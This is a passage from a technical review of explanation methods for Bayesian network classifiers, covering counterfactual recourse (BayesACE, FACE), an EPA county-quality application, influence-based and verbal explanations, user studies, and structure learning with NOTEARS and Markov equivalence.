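| Whitened ∞-norm, features listed as X2, X1 | x1 = 0.5 and x2 anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7 |

The order of the columns in the spreadsheet also changes the margin. With a budget of 0.05, x1 must be at least 0.57 in the counterfactual under the first order and 0.55 under the second, even though the person and the classifier are the same.

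The first order also goes against the graph's arrow, which runs from X1 to X2, because one of its coordinates measures how far X1 is from the value predicted from X2. This happens because the method factors the inverse covariance matrix, which *Decorrelation Before Variable Selection* (2026) points out amounts to reversing the order of the variables.

*Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) notes one remedy, which is to whiten with the symmetric square root of the matrix. The result doesn't depend on the order of the columns, and in the example it is (0.5, 0.5). Another remedy is to use the conditional Gaussian classifier's natural coordinates, which are each feature's deviation from the mean predicted from its parents, divided by its standard deviation. These don't depend on the column order either, but they do depend on the direction of the arrows.

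The simplest remedy is to use the 2-norm, which would also make the adversary's problem easier to solve. The possible slips would then form an ellipsoid, and Mutapcic and Boyd list an exact method for that case. Without the linear program, the straight-sided regions are unnecessary.

When features are only rescaled, the ∞-norm gives a box-shaped safe region, which the user can read as a separate range for each feature. Maragno and colleagues use it this way, and give the example of a loan that the bank would approve for any salary between $50,000 and $54,200. Whitening slants the region, so how far a person may miss one target depends on how far they have missed the others.

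### Accuracy, black boxes and users

Liao and colleagues report times, rounds, coverage and some distances, but not how often their classifiers are right. On the same diabetes data, Maragno and colleagues found test accuracies between 59% and 77% for several other classifiers. One set of boosted trees was right on 99% of its training cases but only 62% of the test cases. Readers can't tell where the conditional Gaussian classifiers fall in that range, or whether adding arrows improved them.

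They also do not compare their method with one for black-box models, although Maragno and colleagues had already applied the same alternating search and theorem to decision trees, tree ensembles and neural networks on all three data sets. Maragno and colleagues encode every split of a tree, or every unit of a network, in the optimisation problem, so their guarantees apply to the model itself. This weakens the claim that nobody can verify black-box counterfactuals against the model.

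Running times were shorter for the Gaussian classifier on small problems. With eight features and a budget of 0.05, a network with 100 hidden units took 5.9 seconds on average, and none of the 20 runs for 100 boosted trees finished within 1,000 seconds. On the ionosphere data, however, a network with 10 hidden units took 3.0 seconds and finished all 20 runs, with a test accuracy of 89%. The Gaussian TAN took 4.0 seconds, and two of its 25 runs were unfinished after an hour. The comparison is rough because the computers, distance measures and budgets differed. A budget of 0.05 in the earlier work means 5% of a feature's whole range, which is usually a wider margin than 5% of a standard deviation.

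Liao and colleagues conclude that their counterfactuals have "stronger semantic consistency", but they did not measure this. They could have checked, for example, whether the counterfactuals from TAN resemble real cases more closely than those from naive Bayes. They also left testing the explanations with users to future work. Only the diabetes data describe people who might act on the advice.

### Points that are unlikely in both classes

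The log-odds constraint depends only on the ratio of two probabilities, so a point can satisfy it even when both are very small. In the two-feature example, (0.5, −3) satisfies it exactly as well as (0.5, 0.4), even though −3 is more than five standard deviations below the expected value of X2 under the model. Only the distance measure steers the search away from such points.

The nearest counterfactual can be implausible when the decision boundary lies in a region with almost no data. Suppose a single feature has mean 0 in class 0 and mean 10 in class 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The nearest counterfactual for someone at 0 is 5, which is five standard deviations from either mean. Fewer than one in three million members of class 0 would have a value that high. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this problem for well-separated classes.

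It can also arise when the classes overlap, as in the earlier example of a feature with mean 0 in both classes and standard deviations of 1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1. A person at 0 can reach class 1 by moving to 1.4, which is an ordinary value in either class. If the bank requires a higher probability of class 1, the person has to move to a value less typical of that class. For a probability of 99%, they have to move to 3.8, and only about 6% of class 1 are that far from the mean. For 99.99%, they have to move to 5.1, and the share falls to 1%.

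One solution is to require a minimum density, so that the counterfactual is reasonably common in class 1. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) notes that counterfactuals are often implausible without such a requirement. It also notes that a mixture of Gaussians can provide the requirement as convex quadratic constraints, which solvers handle well. A conditional Gaussian classifier already contains the Gaussian for class 1, and the points above any given density form an ellipsoid, so the constraint would be easy to add.

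Setting a minimum density makes the change larger. In the example with means of 0 and 10, requiring the counterfactual to be within two standard deviations of the class 1 mean would move it from 5 to 8. The minimum also applies only to the counterfactual itself, so someone who changes gradually from 0 to 8 would still have to pass through values that almost nobody has.

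## Recommended changes that stay among likely cases

With one feature, a path between the classes must cross any sparsely populated gap between them, but with several features, a longer path may avoid the gap by passing only through common states. BayesACE, which appeared in August 2025, searches for such paths. According to *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning*, it uses a conditional Gaussian network to estimate how likely each combination of features is. It then recommends a path of straight segments from the present state, through up to three intermediate states, to a state in the desired class.

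### Real records as stepping stones

BayesACE builds on FACE, an earlier method by Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), who argued that a realistic counterfactual may still be out of reach. For example, a counterfactual might require a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double their salary, which may be hard without first learning new skills.

FACE links training records that are close together and gives each link a weight, which is its length multiplied by a number that rises as the data around its midpoint get sparser. The user sets a minimum density and a minimum class probability for the end point. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest route through a network, then finds the chain of records with the lowest total weight from the applicant to a record that meets both minimums. Poyiadzi and colleagues tried this on an artificial data set and on images of handwritten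 digits, where the path from a zero to an eight passed through other zeros.

Every step of the path, including the end point, is a real person's record, which is a problem if the data are private. The links would also need a lot of memory, about 80 gigabytes for 100,000 records.

### What a path costs

BayesACE uses the records only to fit the network, and the path can then go anywhere. Its cost is

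∫ −log p(x) ds

where p(x) is the density at each point and ds is a small step along the path. Suppose a direct route has length 4 and crosses a region with a density of 0.001, while a detour has length 6 and a density of 0.05. The direct route costs 4 × 6.9 = 27.6 and the detour costs 6 × 3.0 = 18.0, so the program takes the detour.

The result depends on the units. Measuring both features in units a hundred times smaller makes the lengths 400 and 600 and divides the densities by 10,000. The direct route then has a total weight of about 6,400 and the detour about 7,300. In units ten times larger than the original ones, the detour has a density of 5 and a negative total weight, so lengthening it would lower its weight further. FACE avoids negative weights by assuming that the density estimate lies between 0 and 1, but the density of a continuous feature can exceed 1.

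Giving every feature a variance of 1 removes the effect of units, but the path still depends on the number of features. An independent normal feature adds at least 0.92 to −log p, even at its most common value. With 126 such features, each unit of path length adds at least 116 to the path's total. Passing through a region fifty times less likely adds only 3.9 more per unit, or about 3%, so the path with the lowest total is almost straight.

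The penalty parameter counteracts this by controlling a non-linear transform of −log p that penalizes unlikely regions disproportionately. With a fifth power, for example, the 3% difference would become 18%. BayesACE's developers acknowledge that the parameter is hard to control and that users may have to try several values.

The program uses a genetic algorithm to find a low-cost path. It starts with 100 candidate paths whose end points are likely enough and have a high enough probability of the desired class. It then combines pairs of paths, makes random changes and favours the results with lower costs. The search ends after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if 20 rounds bring no significant improvement. Dijkstra's algorithm guarantees the lowest-cost path among the stored records. The genetic algorithm isn't restricted to those records, but it doesn't guarantee that its path has the lowest possible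 cost.

### The network against a better density estimate

The developers first tested the method on 15 artificial data sets. They fitted kernel density estimates to real data and drew new cases from those estimates, so they knew the true density and could use it to score every path. They used each method to search for 5,400 counterfactuals.

They also ran the same search with a normalising flow, a neural network that learns a density by reshaping a simple bell curve in a series of reversible steps, in place of the Bayesian network. This version found paths with significantly lower costs than FACE did. BayesACE had a median cost of −0.07, on a scale where zero is the average of all the methods, compared with 0.08 for FACE using the flow's density, but the difference was not statistically significant. BayesACE did better at low penalties and FACE at high ones, where an accurate density matters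 more. None of the data sets was close to a multivariate normal distribution, which put the Gaussian network at a disadvantage.

FACE was also at a disadvantage. Each data set contains 15,000 to 50,000 cases, but the developers let FACE build its paths from only 1,000 of them. More cases would have given it more paths to choose from.

These results suggest that the gain over FACE comes from letting the path pass through points that are not existing records, and that the Bayesian network loses some of that gain because it describes the data less well. However, the network is simpler to tune, and people can inspect it. BayesACE rarely needs more than one intermediate point. One reason may be that the network models each class as a single multivariate normal, which has no gaps, so gaps can arise only between classes.

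A user who only wants a likely path to the desired class does not need a Bayesian network, because other recent methods find likely counterfactuals without a graph. *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to compress each case into a short code, then moves the code in steps towards a typical code for the desired class. This gives the user a series of options from the nearest to the most plausible. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (Tan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) steers the path with a learned density score.

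### A network of US counties

The main application uses an index of environmental quality from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). EPA's *Environmental Quality Index 2006-2010, Technical Report* explains how the agency scored every US county in five domains:

- **Air:** concentrations or emissions of about 40 pollutants.
- **Water:** mostly contaminants in public water supplies.
- **Land:** farming, pesticides, mines, industrial sites and radon.
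- **Built environment:** businesses, roads, housing, commuting and walkability.
- **Sociodemographic:** income, education, home values, vacant housing, crime and voting.

EPA used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of a set of variables that captures the most variation. It applied the method within each of the five domains, then again to combine the domain scores into an overall index. BayesACE's developers kept 126 of 139 variables for 3,142 counties, reversed the index so that higher means better, and sorted the counties into seven categories, with category 1 the best. They then looked for ways to move a county up two categories.

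They learned the graph from data under constraints. They allowed each variable at most three parents and required an arrow from the overall category to each domain index. They banned arrows from the overall category to individual indicators, from a domain's index to another domain's indicators, and between indicators in different domains. For example, EPA's list includes trichloroethylene as both an air pollutant and a water contaminant, but the network can't link the two directly.

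Under these rules, the classifier predicts a county's category from its five domain indices alone, because the indicators add no information once the indices are known. A recommended path may reduce a pollutant because counties with a better air index usually have less of it, but the reduction itself has no effect on the predicted category. EPA calculates each index from its indicators by a fixed formula, while the network models the relationship as a regression with random error, so the recommended pollutant levels may not produce the recommended index.

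The developers measured the effect of one of these rules, the limit of three parents, which lowered the mean log-likelihood from −123.35 to −137.89, as mentioned earlier. With a difference of 14.54, the network without the limit gives a typical county a density about two million times higher, or about 12% higher for each of the 126 variables. The normalising flow reached −98.93, so the limit accounts for more than a third of the limited network's shortfall relative to the flow. If these figures come from the same counties that the developers used to fit the models, they may exaggerate the limit's effect, because extra arrows can fit chance patterns.

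Limiting each variable to at most three parents makes its regression easy to read on its own. The whole graph is still too large to show, and the developers' diagrams include only eight indicators per domain. The developers did not test whether experts understand the restricted network better, or whether the recommendations change without the limit.

### Los Angeles, New York and Conejos

With penalties of 3 and 5, BayesACE's paths scored significantly better than FACE's and changed fewer variables. With penalties of 10 and 15, FACE's paths scored better. BayesACE's success at low penalties is impressive because FACE used the more accurate flow here. But the comparison excluded the version of BayesACE's search that uses the flow, on the grounds that it is less transparent. The county results therefore can't show whether the network contributed to that success or whether the freer search accounts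 for all of it.

The developers describe three counties in detail, each with the goal of moving from category 3 to category 1. For Conejos, a rural county in Colorado, BayesACE mainly recommends better infrastructure, including public transport and roads. Its recommendations change the indices by 2.59 on average, compared with 3.67 for FACE and 4.5 for Wachter's algorithm, a well-known method that looks for a nearby counterfactual without considering density. For New York, all three methods prioritize air quality and lower the sociodemographic index, by 2.7 with BayesACE, 3.7 with FACE and 5.7 with Wachter's algorithm.

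For Los Angeles, BayesACE mainly improves water and infrastructure, while the sociodemographic index falls by 1.9, a large drop given that EPA scales each index to a standard deviation of 1. FACE instead recommends raising that index by 0.6. Because BayesACE's path is easier, the developers suggest that Los Angeles may be unable to improve its overall score and its sociodemographic index together. But FACE's end points are always real records, so at least one actual county has the combination that FACE recommends, though this doesn't show that Los Angeles could become like that county.

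EPA's weights offer a simpler explanation for the fall. On EPA's original scale, where higher scores are worse, the domains have these weights in the overall index:

| Domain | All counties | Metropolitan counties only |
|---|---|---|
| Air | +0.67 | −0.13 |
| Water | +0.22 | −0.09 |
| Land | +0.30 | +0.23 |
| Built environment | +0.62 | +0.67 |
| Sociodemographic | −0.15 | +0.68 |

In the index for all counties, worse sociodemographic conditions slightly improve the overall score, probably because rural counties tend to be poorer but less polluted. In EPA's separate index for metropolitan counties, the same conditions make the score much worse. The predicted fall therefore follows at least partly from the developers' choice of index, though they present it as a warning that environmental policies could harm housing and fairness.

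The readable graph is useful here because it shows a negative arrow from the overall index to the sociodemographic one, which prompts a reader to ask why and look up EPA's weights. A normalising flow could have learned the same relationship without making it visible.

The recommendations for individual indicators are weaker. BayesACE's recommendation for Los Angeles is to lower the concentrations of two pesticides, methoxychlor and dinoseb, and the developers infer that policy should focus on local agriculture. But EPA suspended all uses of dinoseb on an emergency basis in 1986, according to a Department of Justice brief, and all pesticide uses of methoxychlor were suspended in 2000. The contaminant data cover 1998 to 2005, so farmers had little or no legal use left to give up. The developers also note that most of the flow in the Los Angeles River is wastewater, but these indicators measure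 public water supplies.

### Could a county follow the path?

The data contain one record per county, which summarises several years. If every stage of a path is common, other counties already resemble each stage, but a county may never have moved from one stage to the next. We can't tell from the density whether a policy that changed one indicator would also change the others, because that is a causal question.

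The path cost also ignores direction. A path from age 40 to 30 has the same cost as one from 30 to 40, because both pass through the same common ages. FACE lets the user rule out impossible steps, for example by fixing a person's sex and allowing age only to rise, and Poyiadzi and colleagues call knowledge of such constraints essential. BayesACE's search, as its developers describe it, limits only the likelihood and class probability of the end point. EPA's indicators include the share of a county in extreme drought and its Democratic vote in the 2008 presidential election, neither of which a county government can change. A genetic algorithm could easily hold such variables fixed, though the resulting path might be longer, or there might be no path at all.

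EPA warns against using the index in this way. Its web page *Environmental Quality Index (EQI)* says that the index is for research, is not a diagnostic tool and should not be used to target regulation. It also says not to compare the 2006–2010 index with the one for 2000–2005, because the methods changed. Among metropolitan counties, the correlation between the two versions is −0.71, so counties that scored well in one tended to score badly in the other. If Los Angeles had followed a recommendation based on the earlier index, the later one could not have shown whether it worked.

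## Explanations that follow the arrows, and how well readers understand them

One arrow in the county network prompted a useful question about EPA's weights, but readers had to find it in a graph of more than 100 variables. In *Relation-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Albini, Rago and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to pick out the connections that matter for a single prediction. One of their tests used a classifier that predicts whether a prisoner will violate parole. Like compilation, the method needs features with a limited set of values.

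### Critical and potential influence

An influence runs from a variable to whatever the classifier infers from it. In naive Bayes it therefore runs against the arrow, from a feature to the class. For a given case, an influence can have one of two labels:

- **Critical:** if this feature had any other value and the rest stayed the same, the prediction would change.
- **Potential:** the influence isn't critical, but for some combination of the other features, changing this one would move the prediction away from its present class.

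In the university admissions example, the classifier rejects a student who has only work experience. Grades are critical for this student, because good grades alone would lead to admission. A first application and the exam are potential influences, because each makes a difference only to a student who already has the other.

The program turns these labels into a graph. It starts from the prediction and adds every variable that has a critical or potential influence on it. If the classifier also had to infer one of those variables, the program repeats the step from that variable.

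A student with none of the four features has four potential influences and no critical ones. Giving this student work experience makes grades critical, so the labels can guide a search for changes that would reverse a decision. On the parole data, such a search needed 2.1 changes on average, compared with 3.0 with random changes. On the congressional votes, it needed 4.7 instead of 9.5. Random changes are a weak baseline, though, and in naive Bayes, sorting the features by possible loss finds the smallest number of changes directly.

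Each prediction has exactly one graph but can have many sufficient reasons, so readers given the graph don't have to choose between explanations. The parole predictions had about three sufficient reasons each, containing half of the eight features on average. The graphs were longer, containing three quarters of the features.

### The parole case

The parole classifier is a naive Bayes model of 675 records, and it was right on 87.3% of its test cases. One record describes a white woman aged 39 to 46 with several offences, including larceny. The classifier predicts that she will not violate parole. Both "white" and "female" are critical to this prediction, meaning that changing either one alone would have led the classifier to predict a violation.

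Sufficient reasons partly reveal this bias, although Albini and colleagues say they don't bring it out. A sufficient reason guarantees the prediction whatever the values of the features it leaves out. Changing either race or sex alone reverses the prediction here, so every sufficient reason for this case must include both "white" and "female". However, a sufficient reason doesn't show that changing either one is enough to reverse the prediction.

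An auditor can find a critical influence by changing one feature and running the classifier again. This works with a neural network too, so it depends little on using a Bayesian network. The Bayesian network's probabilities are more useful for judging how widespread the problem is. In naive Bayes, being white adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds, but race is critical only for people close enough to the threshold. Race affected the probability even in the 547 of 675 records where no feature was critical, which an auditor looking only for critical influences would miss.

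The classifier may also be poor at predicting who violates parole. A later version had an accuracy of 88.8%, but its F1 score averaged over the two classes was only 0.69, so it must have been much worse at recognising one of the classes than its accuracy suggests.

### Explanations with a middle step

The parole graph has a single layer because naive Bayes has nothing between the features and the class. *Influence-Driven Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Rago, Albini and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to chains of classifiers. In its small example, one naive Bayes classifier uses temperature and air pressure to predict whether it is raining. Another uses wind, temperature and the predicted rain to decide whether to play outside.

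Suppose the wind is low, the temperature medium and the pressure low. The classifier compares

- rain: 0.67 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.126
- no rain: 0.33 × 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.003

which gives a 97% probability of rain. High pressure would change the last factors to 0.25 and 0.98 and lower the probability to 21%. Low pressure is therefore critical for rain, and rain turns out to be critical for staying inside. The explanation is a chain from low pressure to rain to not playing outside, and wind and temperature drop out.

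SHAP and LIME, another attribution method, connect the inputs directly to the final answer, so their explanations leave out rain. When Rago and colleagues used LIME to explain the rain prediction, the explanation failed the check against the model because it gave wind a negative contribution, even though the classifier doesn't use wind to predict rain.

Middle steps could matter more in medicine. In a network for diagnosing sick babies, Albini and colleagues found a case where grunting was critical for inferring abnormal lung tissue, which was critical for diagnosing lung disease. A doctor could question either inference separately.

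These chains describe the computation exactly, because each classifier passes on only its most probable answer. Exact calculation in a Bayesian network instead averages over the possible values of a hidden variable, as in Shih's example, without choosing "rain" or "no rain", so a chain drawn from such a network would simplify what the model computes.

### Support, attack and nine data sets

Rago and colleagues also define influences that only raise or lower a probability. In the strict version, a value supports a prediction if every alternative value would make that prediction less probable, and attacks it if every alternative would make it more probable. A looser version compares the value with the average of its alternatives, weighted by how common they are. The two versions are the same for yes-or-no variables, but when variables have more values, the strict one leaves many influences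 unlabelled. On the parole data, the strict version labelled 66% of influences and the looser one labelled 100%. On a data set about emotions, the figures were 16% and 81%.

They tested six naive Bayes classifiers and three chains. For naive Bayes, the looser version agreed with LIME about the direction of an influence 94% of the time on average, and with SHAP 83% of the time. For the chains, agreement fell to 33% with LIME and 29% with SHAP. LIME and SHAP describe the influence of inputs on outputs, while the new method describes individual links, so the low figures are not evidence that LIME and SHAP were wrong. In the baby network, 64% of the links connect two inferred variables, and neither LIME nor SHAP can show those links.

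The new method explained a prediction from the baby network in less time than it takes to make 60 predictions, while LIME makes 5,000 by default. Finding critical and potential influences takes much longer because the time grows exponentially. Rago and colleagues could not compute them for COMPAS or for a German credit data set.

The looser labels can mislead. A reader who sees "support" will probably assume that any other value would have made the prediction less likely. On the parole data, this assumption, or the equivalent one for an attack, was false for 13.3% of the sampled influences, compared with 13.2% for LIME and 13.8% for SHAP. These figures don't match Rago and colleagues' statement that their method did significantly better than the others on all the naive Bayes classifiers.

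### What is lost without probabilities

None of these graphs shows how strong an influence is. If an applicant to the university has all four features, the graph shows four potential influences with identical labels, although grades matter far more than the exam. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that LIME and SHAP provide weights while their own explanations don't, and suggest adding scores in future work.

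Like the formulas from compilation, the graphs don't show how close the case is to the threshold. The reader can tell from the two critical influences that the parole prediction is fragile, but not whether the probability of a violation would rise to 51% or 90% if the woman's race were different. A parole board might treat those two probabilities differently.

### Putting a path into words

*Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that writes explanations in sentences and keeps a rough measure of strength. The program traces the paths from the observed facts to the variable of interest and calculates how much each step changes the log-odds. It uses "strongly" for a change of more than 1, "moderately" for one between 0.5 and 1, and "weakly" for one between 0.1 and 0.5. In a small lung disease network,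 it explains that an abnormal X-ray makes "tuberculosis or cancer" strongly more likely, and that this, together with the absence of tuberculosis, makes lung cancer strongly more likely.

The program has to decide which paths to describe together. Suppose A and B are fair coin tosses, and C is true only if both come up heads. C starts with a probability of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. Learning that A is heads triples the odds, and so does learning that B is heads. If the program presented these as separate arguments, a reader who combined them would get odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, when C is in fact certain. The program therefore compares the combined effect with the product of the separate ones and joins the paths when the difference is too large.

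Sevilla and colleagues call their measure of a step's effect "purely heuristic". Because it approximates the network's calculation, an explanation can misstate the strength of a step even when the network's probabilities are exact. The method also covers only discrete variables, so it does not apply to conditional Gaussian classifiers.

### Ratings from the general public

In *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025) showed these explanations to 124 people recruited online. All had at least a technical or community college education, and most had little experience of Bayesian networks. After a short introduction, they took a five-question quiz. About 85% knew that evidence can change probabilities against the direction of an arrow, but only 65% could identify an example of a node.

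Each participant then saw one of two car insurance cases. In one, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and medical treatment had cost about $10,000. These facts raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8% to 55.3%. Participants rated the prediction alone, then read and rated an explanation of two paths.

Most participants agreed that the explanation was clear, helped them understand and increased their trust. This understanding was self-reported, because the only test of what they knew was a quiz they took before seeing any explanation. Babakov and colleagues write in their abstract that explanations "significantly improved user understanding and trust", but they report no statistical test, and participants rated different statements before and after. There was also no comparison group without the explanation. A fluent but wrong explanation might have earned similar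 ratings.

The ratings also come from only 88 of the 124 people. Babakov and colleagues removed 25 for scoring below four out of five on the quiz, and others for rushing or giving unusable answers. These exclusions make the data cleaner but leave out many of the people most likely to struggle with an explanation.

The written comments are more informative than the ratings. Several participants were confused because the text described one path as "weakly" raising the probability of severe damage, while the diagram, which covered all the evidence together, showed a large rise. Others asked where the starting probabilities came from, or why a path left out a fact that seemed relevant.

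### Measured understanding

Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) begin *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* by noting that Bayesian networks have a reputation for transparency, yet "people have trouble understanding them". Their study gave people questions with right and wrong answers.

They divided 124 participants, mostly with little or no experience of such networks, into four groups. One group saw a network with its probabilities, and the others also had written explanations, coloured and animated arrows, or both. The networks were about invented subjects, so that participants could not answer from common sense. In one, learning that someone uses a sunscreen raises the probability that they have a made-up skin disease by 28 percentage points. Sunscreen users are more likely to have visited a certain beach, which accounts for a rise of 32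 points, while the direct arrow from sunscreen to disease accounts for a fall of 4.

The table shows how many times higher the odds of a correct answer were in each group than in the group without explanations.

| Question about | Text | Coloured arrows | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect of one fact | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| How facts change each other's effect | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| The effect along a path | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

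All nine differences are statistically significant, with gains of 0.21 to 0.51 marks on questions worth one mark each. However, the explanations contained the answers to these questions. For example, one question was how much the path through the beach increased the probability of disease, and the text said that it "greatly increases" it. The results show that people could find and use information that the ordinary display didn't give them.

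Some questions required an inference beyond the explanation, such as what would happen if the person had also eaten ice cream sold at the beach. None of the groups with explanations did significantly better on these. With only three such questions, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it provides no evidence that participants learned to reason with the network themselves. Across all groups, the median scores on the two networks were 62% and 52%.

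The group without explanations was also at a disadvantage compared with users of real software, because Nyberg and colleagues had removed the usual options to enter new facts and look up the probability tables. They wrote the explanations by hand for small networks and say the approach would scale poorly.

Participants with explanations rated the system's usability at 57 to 60 out of 100, compared with 50 for the group without them. Nearly all of this difference was associated with their higher scores, although nobody had told them their scores. This gives mild support for using ratings as a measure, but scores and ratings had a correlation of only 0.41.

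### Which counterfactuals people prefer

A prisoner cannot act on "white" or "female" as advice, though both findings are useful to an auditor. In *Evaluating the Usefulness of Counterfactual Explanations from Bayesian Networks*, Butz, Hommersom and colleagues (2024) asked which changes people find most helpful. They calculated counterfactuals from three networks, about heartburn, car accidents and loans, whose arrows they took to be causal. Respondents made 13 choices between pairs of explanations. One pair offered "you had less stomach acid" and "you ate a banana" as ways to avoid heartburn. Stomach acid is the direct cause, but a person can choose to eat a banana.

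The 49 valid respondents preferred the change they considered easier to make in 402 of 637 answers, or 63%. The preference was strongest for heartburn (70%) and weakest for loans (57%), where it fell just short of statistical significance. A change's distance from the outcome in the graph had no consistent effect. People preferred more distant causes in the accident case and closer ones in the loan case.

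Many explanation methods use only variables near the outcome, but these results suggest that following the arrows further back can produce better advice. Someone has to specify which changes are practical, because this can't be determined from the network. The respondents judged usefulness and never saw the networks, so the results don't show whether counterfactuals help people understand a model.

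*What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (2021) describes an earlier survey that compared four ways to explain a network: a tree of arguments, a scenario, a table and sentences. According to Butz and colleagues, participants found the networks themselves easier to interpret than the explanations. This survey, too, measured how well people felt they understood.

### The missing comparison

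None of these studies compares readers of a Bayesian network with readers of a black-box model that comes with explanations. Nyberg and colleagues compared a network with explanations to the same network without them, and the other studies either had no comparison group or compared explanations with one another. So these studies can't show that people understand a Bayesian network better than, for example, boosted trees with SHAP values. A direct test would be to train both models on the same data and ask each group of readers to predict their model's output for new cases.

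None of the studies used a language model to write the explanations. Nyberg and colleagues consider this a natural next step because fixed templates adapt poorly to larger networks, but they warn that a language model could misrepresent the network's reasoning. A template always uses the same word for the same size of effect. If a language model wrote the explanations, a program would have to check each statement about a rise or fall against the network before anyone relied on it.

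## When the learned graph is wrong or could be drawn another way

Checking an explanation against a network assumes the network's arrows are right, but often a program chose those arrows from data. For example, Liao and colleagues tested their counterfactuals on diabetes data from women of Pima Indian heritage, aged 21 or over, who lived near Phoenix, Arizona. To build the BAN, they learned the arrows among the eight features with an algorithm called NOTEARS. It returned 18 arrows out of a possible 28 (one for each pair of features). For a simpler version, they allowed each feature at most two parents and kept the arrows with the largest weights, which left 12. The paper gives these counts but doesn't show the arrows.

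### How a program chooses arrows

Eight features can form about 784 billion graphs without cycles. Score-based search looks for a graph with a high score, which is usually its fit to the data minus a penalty for extra parameters. Hill-climbing, a simple version, starts with no arrows. At each step it tries adding, deleting or reversing each arrow, skips changes that would create a cycle, and makes the change that improves the score most. It stops when no single change improves the score, but the resulting graph may score well below the best one.

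Many of these steps are ties, because an arrow between two features that have no other arrows yet usually improves the score equally in either direction. *The Impact of Variable Ordering on Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (2022) found that a widely used program breaks such ties by the order of the columns in the data. These early choices affect later ones, including which variables end up joined. *Stable Structure Learning with HC-Stable and Tabu-Stable Algorithms* (2025) removes this effect by working out an order for the variables from their scores. The same data then always produce the same graph, whatever the order of the columns, but a tied arrow still fits equally well in both directions.

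Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, replaced the step-by-step search with a single optimisation over a matrix W, which holds a weight for every possible arrow. NOTEARS looks for the weights that minimise

(1/2n) ‖X − XW‖² + λ Σ|w|

where X is the table of data and n is the number of cases. The first part is the squared error when a weighted sum of the other features predicts each feature. The second adds up the sizes of the weights, which pushes unhelpful ones towards zero. The weights must also satisfy

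h(W) = trace(e^(W∘W)) − d = 0

where d is the number of features and W∘W contains the squares of the weights. This function adds up every route that follows the arrows back to its starting point, counting longer routes less. It is zero only if there are no such routes, which is exactly the condition that the graph has no cycles.

With two features and a weight of 0.8 in each direction, h is 0.42. If either weight is zero, so is h. NOTEARS typically begins with weights in both directions and raises the penalty on h in rounds until one weight in each pair is close to zero. It then deletes any arrow whose weight is below a threshold. The method is guaranteed only to find a solution that small changes can't improve, although Zheng and colleagues found that its solutions were often close to the best possible in tests with 10 variables.

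They also tried NOTEARS on measurements of 11 proteins and other molecules in human immune cells, for which biologists have an accepted network of 20 arrows. NOTEARS found 16 arrows, and turning its graph into the accepted one would take 22 additions, deletions and reversals. A score-based search found 17 arrows, and its graph would also need 22 changes. A graph with no arrows would need only 20.

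### Reversing an arrow without changing a prediction

Even a perfect search can leave the direction of an arrow undetermined, because different graphs can imply the same conditional independences. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent. Two graphs are Markov equivalent when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders. A collider is a variable with two parents that are not joined by an arrow.

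Suppose arrows run from age to weight and from weight to blood pressure. Age and blood pressure are then independent once weight is known. The same holds if both arrows are reversed, or if both point away from weight. But if both point into weight, weight is a collider, and age and blood pressure are independent only when weight is unknown.

When every feature is normally distributed with a mean linear in its parents, equivalent graphs can represent the same distributions, so observed data can't favour one over another. Adding arrows tends to increase the number of equivalent graphs. A graph of eight features with all 28 arrows has no colliders and has 40,320 equivalent versions, one for each order of the features.

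The earlier two-feature classifier has an arrow from X1 to X2 and log-odds of x1 − 0.5. If we reverse the arrow, X2 has no parent among the features, so its term is the same as in naive Bayes. Given X2, X1 has variance 0.36 and a mean of 0.8·X2 in class 0 and 0.8·X2 + 0.36 in class 1. The two terms are

X2: 0.8·x2 − 0.32

X1: x1 − 0.8·x2 − 0.18

They add up to x1 − 0.5, as before. For a case at (1, 1), the results are:

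| | Arrow from X1 to X2 | Arrow from X2 to X1 |
|---|---|---|
| Term for X1 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Term for X2 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| Log-odds of class 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of class 1 | 62% | 62% |

If we explain the prediction by the terms the classifier adds up, X1 gets all the credit under the first graph and X2 gets nearly all of it under the second. Both explanations are true of the model, but the choice between them depends on the direction of an arrow, which can't be determined from the data. Explanations that trace paths along the arrows have the same weakness.

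Sufficient reasons don't change, because they depend only on the decision function. Under either graph, x1 = 1 guarantees class 1 whatever X2 is. Counterfactuals don't change either, as long as the distance doesn't depend on the arrows. Liao and colleagues' distance uses the covariance matrix of a class, which is the same for both graphs. With the 2-norm, the nearest point on the boundary is therefore (0.5, 0.6) in both cases.

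In this example, a search that penalises extra arrows could choose the first graph over the second, but that wouldn't show that X1 causes X2. X2's regression on X1 is the same in both classes, so we could delete the arrow from the class to X2 in the first graph without losing anything, while the second graph needs all its arrows. The shortened first graph is a chain from the class to X1 to X2, which is equivalent to the chain from X2 to X1 to the class.

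Researchers sometimes choose the direction of an arrow at random. *Investigating the validity of structure learning algorithms in identifying risk factors* (2024) applied 14 algorithms to a different set of diabetes data. When an algorithm left some edges undirected, the researchers replaced its output with a random graph from the equivalence class. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but a reader of the finished graph couldn't tell which arrows had been given a random direction.

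A method called LiNGAM can recover the direction of an edge under stronger assumptions, namely that the relationships are linear and the random variation is not normal. A conditional Gaussian classifier assumes that the variation is normal within each class, so LiNGAM can help only to the extent that this assumption is wrong.

### Units that turn arrows round

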